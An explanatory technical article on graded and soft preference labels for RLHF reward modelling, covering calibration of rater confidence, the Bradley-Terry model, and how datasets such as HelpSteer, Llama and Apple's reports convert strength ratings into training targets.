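# Asking raters how confident they are: calibrated graded labels for preference-based fine-tuning

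## What is a graded preference label, and why would anyone collect one?

Language models learn to write from enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them further to make their writing useful. In part of this training, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses of the kind people picked. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes it as one part of a larger process. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now train the model on the result of that check. They use human comparisons mostly for style and for "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

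A person who makes these comparisons is a rater, and one prompt with its two responses, A and B, is a preference pair. The simplest record of the rater's choice is a hard label, which is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. Many projects also ask raters how much better the chosen response is (a strength rating, such as "slightly better" or "much better") or how sure they are (a confidence report, in words or as a percentage). A graded label is any training label that includes this strength or confidence information along with the choice.

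The strength of a rater's preference can differ from the rater's confidence in it. A rater may be certain that A is better but think it only slightly better, because B is identical except for one spelling mistake. Or a rater may suspect that A is far better but be unsure, because the judgment depends on a medical claim that the rater cannot check. Most of the scales that developers have described measure strength, but some developers use the ratings as if they measured certainty.

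### From the rater's screen to a training update

In an invented example, the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old could understand. Response A is four plain sentences. Response B is longer and more exact, but uses the word "wavelength" without explaining it. The rater sees the two side by side, chooses A and ticks "slightly better".

To learn from that tick, a developer needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

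P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

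A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number, which serves as a score for a response. The developer trains it on many preference pairs until the differences between its scores predict the raters' choices, then uses the scores to train the main language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. *RewardBench* (2024), a paper on testing reward models, explains that DPO computes a response's score from the probabilities of the language model being trained, so fitting the raters' choices and training the model happen in one step.

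Suppose the reward model currently gives A the 0.73 above. With a hard label of 1, the gap between label and prediction is 0.27, and the training step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to that gap. Repeated steps on the same label keep pushing the scores apart, by smaller and smaller amounts, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. If the developer has instead translated "slightly better" into 0.75, the gap is only 0.02 and the scores hardly move. If the rater had ticked a weaker box, which the developer translates into 0.65, the gap would be −0.08, and the step would pull the two scores together even though the rater chose A.

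The rater's words are converted into a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 that the training procedure treats as the probability that A is preferred to B. The number chosen for each wording therefore determines how far the scores move, and sometimes in which direction.

### What a hard label leaves out

A hard label records which of two responses a rater preferred, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, gives two reasons for wanting this information. The first is that choices under uncertainty depend on it. If most readers like a style of answer slightly better and a few find it useless, whether a model should adopt that style depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, which hard labels don't record. The second is that knowing the strength of preferences can help a reward model generalize to pairs it has not seen.

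A hard label also hides disagreement. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that different raters disagreed on about 20–30% of randomly sampled preference data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. If one rater labels such a pair, the dataset records a 1 or a 0 that another rater might have reversed, with nothing to distinguish it from a label everyone would agree on.

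A reasonable objection to collecting graded labels is that hard labels in bulk already contain the probabilities. If A-like responses beat B-like responses in 70% of many similar pairs, a reward model can learn the 70% from ones and zeros alone. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models on hard labels only and compared the predicted probabilities with how often the higher-scoring response won. The match was very good for models trained on helpfulness data, while predictions from models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

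Preference probabilities can be learned from hard labels, but graded labels can provide them with less rating effort. Learning from hard labels relies on the model to pool evidence across similar pairs, and some pairs resemble few others. Estimating the probability for a single pair by counting votes takes many raters. Even with twenty raters who split 70 to 30, the estimated share has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Asking a rater who has already read both responses how confident they are takes only one more click, which is well worth it if the answer is informative.

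Developers have put the answer to use in three forms. Suppose a rater has marked A "much better".

- **Probability.** The developer writes down a soft label, say 0.95, as the target for the Bradley-Terry probability.
- **Margin.** The label stays hard, but training asks for A's score to exceed B's by some set amount, larger for "much" than for "slightly".
- **Weight.** The label stays hard and the pair counts for more, as though it stood in the dataset three times.

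A soft label of 0.95 is false if raters who say "much better" are right only 75% of the time. A weight of 3 can't be false in this sense because it is a choice about emphasis, so it is judged by how good the resulting model is. A soft label can be judged that way too.

### Calibration and resolution

To check such a statement, we need a criterion for "right". For a weather forecast, the criterion is whether it rained. For a preference it is less obvious, so for now we will count a choice as right when most of a large panel of other raters makes the same choice. The table shows two invented raters who have each judged 100 pairs.

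| Rater | Reported confidence | Judgments | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Omar | 100% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Omar | 80% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Reports are calibrated when, among the judgments reported with confidence c, a fraction c are right. Resolution is the ability to separate right judgments from wrong ones. Ruth is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because she reports the same confidence every time and her reports don't distinguish easy pairs from hard ones. Omar is overconfident at both levels, and when he says 80% he does no better than chance. He still has resolution, because he is right far more often when he says 100% than when he says 80%.

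The Brier score puts both properties into one number. For each judgment, take the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), square it, and average over all judgments. Lower is better; somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Ruth scores 0.21 and Omar 0.22, so by this measure Ruth is slightly ahead. (The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, which makes it a candidate for paying raters.)

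The score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the rater is right overall. That last term is 0.21 for both Ruth and Omar. Ruth's penalty and credit are both zero. Omar's penalty is 0.05, because he is overconfident, and his credit is 0.04.

Omar is the more valuable rater for training. Once the project has measured his habits, it can read his "100%" as 90% and his "80%" as 50%, which lowers his score to 0.17. A similar correction wouldn't help with Ruth, because her soft labels would all be 0.7. They would scale down every preference equally and give no information about which pairs are close beyond what her hard labels give. Raw confidence reports can therefore be worth collecting even when they are badly wrong as probabilities, as long as the project has enough checked judgments to estimate the correction.

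### Strength scales in practice, 2017–2026

Preference-based training has used soft labels since its modern form appeared in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They could prefer either clip, call them equally good or say that they could not be compared. The researchers recorded a tie as one half for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs. They also assumed a 10% chance that a human answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes when the difference is extreme. This assumption caps every predicted probability at 95%.

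Language-model developers then collected finer ratings but at first made little use of them. Anthropic's 2022 interface had what Lambert describes as an 8-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison where the rater expressed only the weakest available preference and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight".

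Meta used more of the information. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), raters had to choose a response and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". That lowest level covers both a small difference and an unsure rater, the two cases illustrated by the spelling mistake and the medical claim. Meta collected over a million comparisons this way and converted the four levels into margins.

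Apple's 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes nearly the same four levels and turns them into soft labels of 0.95 for significantly better, 0.85 for better, 0.75 for slightly better and 0.65 for negligibly better. In Bradley-Terry terms, these are score differences of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Apple's researchers call the numbers a hyperparameter, meaning a setting the developer picks, and write that soft labels worked better for them than Meta's margins.

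In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA introduced a signed scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior". Three to five raters judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three ratings closest to one another, rounded the average, and tried the result as a margin and as a weight. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three ratings lay more than two points apart, and excluded from training another 22% on which the average rounded to zero. These steps are sensible precautions against noise, but they also remove many of the pairs on which people disagree, where a label near one half would have added the most.

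Developers' documentation for 2025 and 2026 is uneven. Apple's 2025 report describes a preference loss like the previous year's. Its June 2026 announcement of a third generation of models describes this part of the process only as "supervised fine-tuning with multi-stage reinforcement learning", which leaves open whether Apple still uses graded labels. Apple promised a technical report to follow. NVIDIA is the most open. It released a larger dataset on the same signed scale, with over 40,000 pairs, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The company's model reports *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) list that dataset among their training data.

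Newer research datasets follow no common format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, offers raters five levels with "about the same" in the middle. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives its 16 raters a forced choice between two reports, with no strength scale. Asking for strength is common, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his post-training course that almost everyone reduces the comparison to chosen and rejected before training.

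Two outside companies supplied the raters for the newer NVIDIA dataset. Scale AI's raters, who judged general, scientific and programming prompts, mostly gave ratings near −2 and 2, while Translated's raters, who judged prompts in languages other than English, mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, openly or tacitly, to give stronger verdicts, but add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. The word "better" means the same thing in both groups if the prompts explain the difference, but not if the training does. In that case, a developer who assigns 0.85 to every "better" is treating a contractor's rating habits as a fact about the responses. This raises the question of whether a developer can use a rater's "much" or "90%" as a probability.

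## What should a rater's confidence be the probability of?

When a rater reports "90%" confidence in a preference, it isn't obvious what the 90% is the probability of. Koriat writes in *Confidence in Personal Preferences* (2012) that personal preferences have "no unique criterion of accuracy". In the example of Ruth and Omar, a choice counted as right if most of a panel agreed with it. A developer could just as well ask whether the rater would choose the same response again, whether an expert would choose it, or whether it is better by a wide margin. These questions can have very different answers for the same pair.

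### Four criteria

A rater's confidence could be the probability that they would pick the same response again next week. A developer can check this by showing them the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If they had reported 90% confidence throughout, they would have been overconfident about repeating their own choices. But repeating a choice is a weak test, because a rater who dislikes bullet points may reject them every time, whatever anybody else thinks.

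A rater's confidence could instead be the probability that another rater would pick A. The right number is then the agreement share, the fraction of a defined population of raters who would choose A over B. The population has to be defined because the share depends on it. For example, ten-year-olds and physics teachers would probably split differently over the two explanations of the blue sky.

Some developers have used their own judgment as the standard. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared summaries on a nine-point scale of how confident they were that one was better. The researchers then worked out, for each rater, the level of confidence above which that rater's choices should match their own 80% of the time. They were not much of an answer key. On one set of comparisons the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed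 with each other 73% of the time. (They reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.)

A verified answer is a firmer standard where one exists, but confidence may not follow it. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that people's confidence on general-knowledge questions followed the answer most people gave, whether or not it was correct. People were surer of their right answers than their wrong ones on questions that most people got right, and surer of their wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong.

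Finally, the rater may be reporting how much better A is, which isn't the probability of anything.

Two hypothetical pairs of responses show how much the criteria can differ. In the comma pair, B's only fault is a missing comma. In the medicine pair, A says two drugs are safe to take together and B says they are dangerous. The rater can't tell which is wrong and picks A because it reads better.

| Criterion | Comma pair | Medicine pair |
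|---|---|---|
| Same rater would choose A again | 98% | 80% |
| Another rater would choose A | 97% | 60% |
| An expert would choose A | Yes | No |
| Size of the quality gap | Tiny | Large |

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) found pairs like the first one, which differed only in punctuation, and told raters to mark the better response as "slightly better". Apple's conversion would turn that label into 0.75, although nearly everyone would make the same choice.

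*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a four-level scale that replaces Llama 2's lowest level, "negligibly better / unsure", with "marginally better", so all four levels now measure strength. Meta trained only on pairs in the top two levels. That filter would drop the comma pair, whose label is almost certainly right, and could keep the medicine pair if the rater believed A's claim without checking it. The filter makes sense for learning from large differences, but it is a poor way to remove doubtful labels.

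Careful wording doesn't fully stop raters from mixing up strength of preference with confidence either. In *Beyond choice*, by Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013), 138 people chose between lotteries and moved a slider to show how much better their choice was. In one pair, one lottery offered a 15% chance of winning £15 and the other a 15% chance of winning £16. Of the 68 people who saw this pair twice, 67 favored the £16 lottery on average. Thirty-nine of them rated it only "slightly better", as one would expect for a small chance of an extra pound, but 12 rated it "very much better". Across the experiment, people pushed the slider to its limit 1,359 times, and in 883 of those cases one lottery had a bigger prize or a better chance of winning and no drawback. Butler and colleagues suspect that some people were using the slider to express confidence that they had chosen correctly.

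### Choices reveal the gap divided by the noise

It might seem that a developer could skip the question and work out the quality gap from enough choices. This fails even with unlimited data. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own amount of noise, q:

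P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((r_A − r_B) / q).

The noise covers everything that makes judgments of the same pair vary. If the comma pair has a gap of 0.07 and noise of 0.02, the ratio is 3.5 and 97% of choices go to A. A gap of 7 with noise of 2 also gives 97%. For the medicine pair, a gap of 4 with noise of 10 gives 60%. Multiplying the gap and the noise by the same number doesn't change how often A is chosen, so we can estimate only their ratio from the choices.

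The standard Bradley-Terry model sets q to 1 for every prompt, so it would score the two comma responses 3.5 apart and the two medicine responses 0.4 apart, even though the difference between the medicine responses matters far more to the user. Strength ratings can show how much a difference matters, which the choices alone don't, but the probability that corresponds to "slightly better" depends on the noise.

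The evidence suggests that the noise is not the same everywhere. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* reports experiments in which people more often chose the item they had previously rated higher when the gap between the ratings was large, and less often when their ratings of the items had varied. Butler and colleagues note that strength can stand in for choice probability if the noise is constant, but their participants' strength ratings varied more between showings when one lottery's advantage was large than when it was small.

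Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison can't determine the noise for a prompt, even if the developer knows the correct margin. Most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses, so they pool evidence across prompts. They caution that the result may not equal the raters' actual noise.

A soft label has to be a probability, so it shouldn't record strength of preference. If the model is meant to represent a population of raters, the right target is the agreement share, the fraction of raters who prefer A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses this share as a soft label and trains several reward models so that, for every pair, the fraction of models preferring A matches it. However, the share doesn't show how firm each rater's preference is. A 60% share could mean that every rater wavers,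 or that 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Asking the same people twice would distinguish these cases.

### The wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption

A developer usually has one rater's label for a pair and wants to learn the agreement share. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state what the labels must satisfy for this to work. Write Z for the graded label that a randomly drawn rater gives, and p for the agreement share. Then for every pair:

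expected value of Z = p.

Individual labels can be far off as long as they average out to the right number for that pair, because the usual training loss is linear in the label. A label of 0.9 and a label of 0.1 on the same pair have the same combined effect as two labels of 0.5. With enough data, the reward model's prediction for each pair settles at the mean label, if the model is flexible enough to fit it.

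Liu and colleagues call this "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Liu and colleagues argue that the assumption is no stricter than the one developers already make for hard labels. The equation is the same, but hard labels satisfy it much more easily. If raters are a random sample of the population and 70% of the population prefers A, then by definition 70% of hard labels will be 1 on average. Graded labels average 0.70 only if the raters' reports are also the right size. Galton's contestants were all guessing the same quantity, but a rater who reports confidence in their own choice isn't guessing the population's share.

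The assumption also differs from calibration. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A in one pair and 50% do in another, and both pairs get a label of 0.7. These labels are perfectly calibrated, because a random rater chooses A 70% of the time across the two pairs, but the label is wrong for each pair. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the same point about classifiers in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*.

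Conversely, hard labels satisfy the assumption for every pair but are badly calibrated as predictions of what another rater would choose. If 70% of raters prefer A, a label of 1 predicts with certainty a choice that 30% of raters would not make. A project could therefore make its raters well calibrated and still end up with biased training labels.

### How honest doubt biases the label

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, and everyone reports 90% confidence in their own choice. A's supporters produce labels of 0.9. B's supporters are 90% confident in B, so they produce labels of 0.1. The mean label is

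0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Hard labels would have averaged 0.70. The raters are overconfident, and yet the average label understates how popular A is.

Now suppose the raters become calibrated. They know how divided people are on this pair but can't tell whether they themselves are in the majority. The chance that a rater and a randomly drawn peer agree is the chance that both choose A plus the chance that both choose B, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If everyone honestly reports 58%, the mean label falls to

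0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.532.

In Bradley-Terry terms, the score difference should be 0.85, but a model trained on these labels learns a difference of 0.13. Better calibration has made the labels much worse. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

| Share choosing A | Mean label if everyone reports 90% | Report calibrated to a random peer | Mean label from those reports |
|---|---|---|---|
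| 0.60 | 0.580 | 0.520 | 0.504 |
| 0.70 | 0.660 | 0.580 | 0.532 |
| 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.680 | 0.608 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.756 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.980 | 0.971 |

The mean stays on the correct side of one half, so the model still learns which response is more popular. But it doesn't learn by how much, and moderate majorities nearly disappear.

For the general case, let a be the average confidence of A's supporters in A, and b the average confidence of B's supporters in B. The mean label is p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b). Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives

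p(1 − a) = (1 − p)(1 − b).

The left side is how much A's supporters lower the mean by expressing doubt, and the right side is how much B's supporters raise it by doing the same. If both groups are equally confident but less than 100% sure, the two sides are equal only when p is one half. For any other value of p, equally confident raters give an unbiased label only if they are 100% confident, which means giving hard labels.

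### What can rescue soft labels

By the same equation, the mean label equals the majority's share, p, only if the minority's doubt is p / (1 − p) times the majority's. On the 70/30 pair, if A's supporters report 90% confidence, B's supporters must report about 77%. The two groups' doubts are then 10 and 23 points, and the mean label is 0.70.

People tend to be surer when they side with the majority, but perhaps not by enough. In Koriat's study of everyday preferences, the majority option drew 70% of choices on average, and confidence averaged 82 for majority choices and 77 for minority ones. His scale ran from "very unsure" to "very sure", so these numbers aren't strictly probabilities. If we treat them as probabilities, the mean label is 0.64 and the doubt ratio is 1.3, but a 70/30 pair requires a ratio of 2.3.

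The requirement is stricter on lopsided pairs. When 90% of raters prefer A and report 90% confidence, the other 10% must report 10% confidence in their own choice. 10% would be an odd answer to "How sure are you?", and a scale that runs from 50% to 100% doesn't allow it. It would be a sensible answer to "What percentage of raters would choose the response you chose?"

The other solution is to ask raters directly about the agreement share. A's supporters should answer 70% and B's supporters 30%, and both answers become the same label, 0.70. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar approach, telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population thinks the response is better. Raters then all estimate the same quantity, as in Galton's contest, so their errors can cancel, though they may not if people tend to assume that others share their tastes. The instruction also doesn't measure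 how much better a response is. A rater who follows it must put the comma pair in the strongest category because almost everyone would agree on which response is better, even though the difference is tiny.

Soft labels risk bias but have lower variance. A single hard label on the 70/30 pair is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If raters instead estimate the agreement share, and their estimates scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the variance is 0.0225, so one estimate is about as precise as the average of nine hard labels. But if the raters share a bias that centers their estimates on 0.65, averaging more estimates can't remove that error, while the average of hard labels keeps getting closer to 0.70. With more than 75 labels of each kind, the hard labels give the more accurate average. Few projects collect 75 labels for one pair, but a reward model pools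 evidence across similar pairs, so a bias that those pairs share matters more as the dataset grows.

Liu and colleagues prove that, among labels that satisfy their assumption, graded labels leave a model no more room to fit noise than hard labels do, and usually less (as measured by Rademacher complexity). The advantage disappears with unlimited data, because all unbiased labels have the same mean. Their experiments can't test whether real raters satisfy the assumption, because Liu and colleagues generated the labels from a reward model in a way that guarantees it.

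Lower variance alone doesn't show that a label is more informative. When everyone reports 90%, the variance drops from 0.21 to 0.13, but a developer could get the same labels without asking about confidence, by replacing every 1 with 0.9 and every 0 with 0.1. The reports help only if they vary between pairs, or between the majority and the minority. Even good agreement shares may not be enough. *ResponseRank* tried them as soft labels and found soft labels difficult to use effectively.

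### Pushing averages away from one half

A similar problem arises in forecasting. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar explain in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2015) that the average of several people's forecasts tends to be too close to one half, even if each person is calibrated. The usual remedy is extremizing, which means moving the average toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

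They illustrate the reason with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Each correctly puts the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have twice as much evidence between them, and the combined probability is 4/5. The average of their forecasts is 2/3 in both cases, so the right amount of extremizing depends on how much their information overlaps. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Jose, 2017) finds that in some cases the best combination is no more extreme than the average.

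*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two explanations for the effect. One is that probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1, so random errors near the ends of the scale mostly push toward the middle. The other is that forecasters allow for what they personally don't know, and this caution stays in the average even though the group knows more. Raters who report 58% because they can't tell which side they are on are showing the same caution.

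How far to push a label toward 0 or 1 depends on the criterion. If a pair has a verified answer, ten raters who split seven to three may justify much more than 70% confidence. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right with probability 84%. If the target is the agreement share, the label should stay near 0.70, because a higher value would misrepresent a divided population as nearly unanimous.

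Forecasters can learn how far to push an average forecast from events that have already happened. To learn this for preferences, a developer needs pairs that many raters have judged. With only one report per pair, there is no average to adjust, so the developer has to push each label separately. If 70% of the labels are 0.58 and the rest are 0.42, moving them all away from 0.5 by the same factor until their mean reaches 0.70 turns them into 1 and 0, which are the hard labels the developer already had.

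## Do strength ratings in preference datasets predict agreement?

Before a developer turns "much better" into a probability, it is worth checking the weaker claim that raters agree more often on choices marked "much better" than on those marked "slightly better", whether with their own later judgments or with other raters. Either check requires several judgments of the same pair, with the individual answers kept, and few preference datasets offer that.

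### The same person, three days later

The ten people who judged pairs twice for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had marked each preference as "much better" or "slightly better". They repeated 34 of their 46 "much better" choices (74%) and 17 of their 29 "slightly better" choices (59%).

The 15-percentage-point difference is in the expected direction. But if we treat all 75 comparisons as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +37 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. The interval should probably be even wider, because one erratic person out of ten can lower a whole group's result. A study would need about 150 repeated choices at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 15-point difference.

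The 59% also looks worse than it is, because participants could answer "about the same", and someone who moved one step, from "slightly better" to "about the same", counted as inconsistent. In the main data, people gave that answer in 148 of 821 judgments, so someone answering at random with those frequencies would choose a given side about 41% of the time, not 50%. Strong judgments might also be repeated more often simply because they are further from the middle of the scale. If every judgment shifts by about one step, only the weak ones will reach or cross the middle.

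Based on this result, the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to fit and test their model. They kept 291 of the 673 pairs with a stated preference, setting aside a lot of data because of 29 repeated judgments.

### Twenty people on the same 600 pairs

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, collected a much larger dataset that lets us compare raters with each other. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of phone screens, which AI models had generated from written descriptions. For each pair, they chose "A much better", "A better", "B better" or "B much better". "Much better" choices matched the majority choice 77.7% of the time, and "better" choices matched it 66.9% of the time.

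A rater's own vote can help form the majority, which would inflate both figures. With 20 voters, this matters only for exact ties, because taking one vote out of an 11–9 split leaves 10–9 or 11–8, and the same screen still has the majority. Only 106 of the 600 pairs split 10–10 or 11–9, and probably a minority of those were exact ties, so leaving out the rater's own vote would likely lower the figures by a few points. The figure for weak choices would probably fall more, because people presumably use the weak options more on divided pairs.

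Matching a majority is also easier than matching one other person. Across all judgments, participants matched the majority about 70% of the time, but two participants agreed on only 62.4% of pairs. A strong choice therefore has less than a 77.7% chance of matching that of one randomly drawn peer.

A bigger problem is that the participants used the scale very differently. About three quarters of all judgments were weak, but the share ranged from 6% for one person to 99.5% for another. Peng and colleagues write that participants "set different bars for what counts as a strong preference". The person who almost always chose "much better" made nearly a fifth of the strong choices (roughly 560 of about 2,900), despite being only a twentieth of the participants.

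The 11-point gap between strong and weak choices therefore reflects both how agreement changes when a given person moves from "better" to "much better" and how it differs between people who favor strong ratings and people who don't. The pooled gap would understate how informative each person's ratings are if the participants who favor strong ratings had unusual tastes, and overstate it if they had conventional ones.

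Another result in the paper avoids this problem. Peng and colleagues sorted the pairs into 20 types of screen and compared the types. All 20 people judged every pair, so their personal habits affect each type equally. Types with a larger share of strong choices also had more agreement, with a correlation of 0.77 (95% interval roughly 0.5 to 0.9). Forms had both the most agreement (72%) and the largest share of strong choices (33%). Agreement was only 54–57% on login pages, media players, camera screens and terms pages.

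This seems to be the best available evidence that strength ratings carry information about agreement, but it concerns averages over 20 people and many pairs. In a training set, a "much better" label usually comes from one person, whose rating habits the developer may not know.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, also found differences in scale use. When people rated items one at a time from 1 to 5, 1s and 5s made up between 10% and 81% of each person's ratings. Raters who compared items in pairs differed less, but one never called a tie and another called ties on a quarter of the pairs. Raters who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

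Thirteen of Peng and colleagues' participants later returned to the 106 most divided pairs, explained their choices and could change them. They kept 92.7%, compared with the 68% overall repeat rate in the memory study. However, they could see their earlier answers, and a retest is informative only if it hides those, because people will defend almost any answer they believe is theirs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare AI responses and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

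### A perfect score that the filter guarantees

The most impressive agreement figures come from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's large open preference dataset. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one rater's vote on a pair and kept the case if the remaining raters all preferred the same response. They then averaged the remaining raters' strength ratings, where 1 is "slightly better", 2 is "better" and 3 is "much better", and checked whether the held-out rater had preferred the same response.

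| Average strength of the other ratings | Held-out votes | Held-out rater agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The 3.65-point difference between the top and bottom rows (confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3) met the criteria that Khorasani and colleagues had set in advance. But people don't agree perfectly on almost 4,000 preference judgments, and the way the dataset was built explains the result.

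Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3 the same way as HelpSteer2. They kept the closest three of each pair's three to five ratings and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. On the signed scale, a 2 ("better") for one response is three points away from even the weakest vote for the other, −1. So if a pair's kept ratings include a "better" or a "much better", none of them favors the other response.

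When the other two ratings average more than 1.5, at least one of them must be a 2 or a 3, and the held-out rater must agree. Disagreement can remain only when one rater marks one response "slightly better" and the other two mark the other response "slightly better".

The audit's counts confirm this. The 7,165 held-out votes came from 2,467 pairs. If each pair has three ratings, a unanimous pair supplies three held-out votes. A pair with a two-to-one split supplies only the dissenter's vote, because removing either of the others leaves two raters who disagree. These totals require 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split pairs. The split pairs are 3.65% of the 3,236 total, which accounts for all of the disagreement in the first row.

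With two remaining ratings, an average in the first row must be either 1 or 1.5, and only votes with an average of 1 can be opposed. The average strength across that row was 1.229, so about 1,750 of its votes had an average of 1, and agreement among those was about 93%. This figure covers only the pairs that passed the filter.

Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% rates hold only when the remaining raters agree, and that the audit doesn't show calibration. A more serious limitation is that NVIDIA had already filtered out the cases that would show strong ratings failing to predict agreement, so the audit could not have detected such a failure.

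The same rule treats divided pairs differently depending on how many people judged them. If there are five ratings, at least three must favor the same response, and ratings on one side never span more than two points, so the rule never discards the pair, however divided the raters are. Suppose they give 3, 3, 2, −2 and −3. The filter keeps 3, 3 and 2, and the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous "much better", although two of the five people strongly preferred the other response.

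### What filtering does to a reliability score

The earlier HelpSteer2 dataset shows how much such a filter can change the reported agreement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They used a version that weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point disagreement counts four times as much as a two-point one.

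Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. The filter raised it to 0.843, and then dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues call the first figure moderate and the others strong, and conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

After the same filtering, raters who answered at random would score almost as well as NVIDIA's raters did. If three raters each picked one of the six options at random, the spread rule would keep 28% of the pairs. Kappa on those pairs would be 0.83, or 0.86 after dropping the averages that round to zero. These figures measure distance in the scale's own numbers. If −1 and 1 count as neighboring steps, they are 0.76 and 0.77.

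NVIDIA's raters agreed far more than chance would predict, since their raw kappa was 0.489 and random ratings would have a kappa of zero. A high kappa after filtering mostly reflects the filtering, so the raw figure is the better measure of how much raters agree. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report a kappa only for the processed data. They credit that figure, 0.89, to recruitment, quality control and filtering together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

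In HelpSteer2, the same raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The final strength rating correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores, so strength closely follows how far apart raters place the responses. The correlation partly reflects raters' consistency within a sitting, since they gave the scores just before comparing the responses. When the helpfulness scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison captures differences that the separate scores miss.

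Weak ratings also seem more affected by irrelevant factors. In HelpSteer2, 56% of the "slightly better" verdicts favored the second response, compared with 52% of the stronger verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may favor the response they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. If stronger models were the cause, the stronger verdicts should favor the second response at least as often as the weak ones. Reading order therefore seems the more likely explanation, though the difference is small.

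### Strong ratings on both sides

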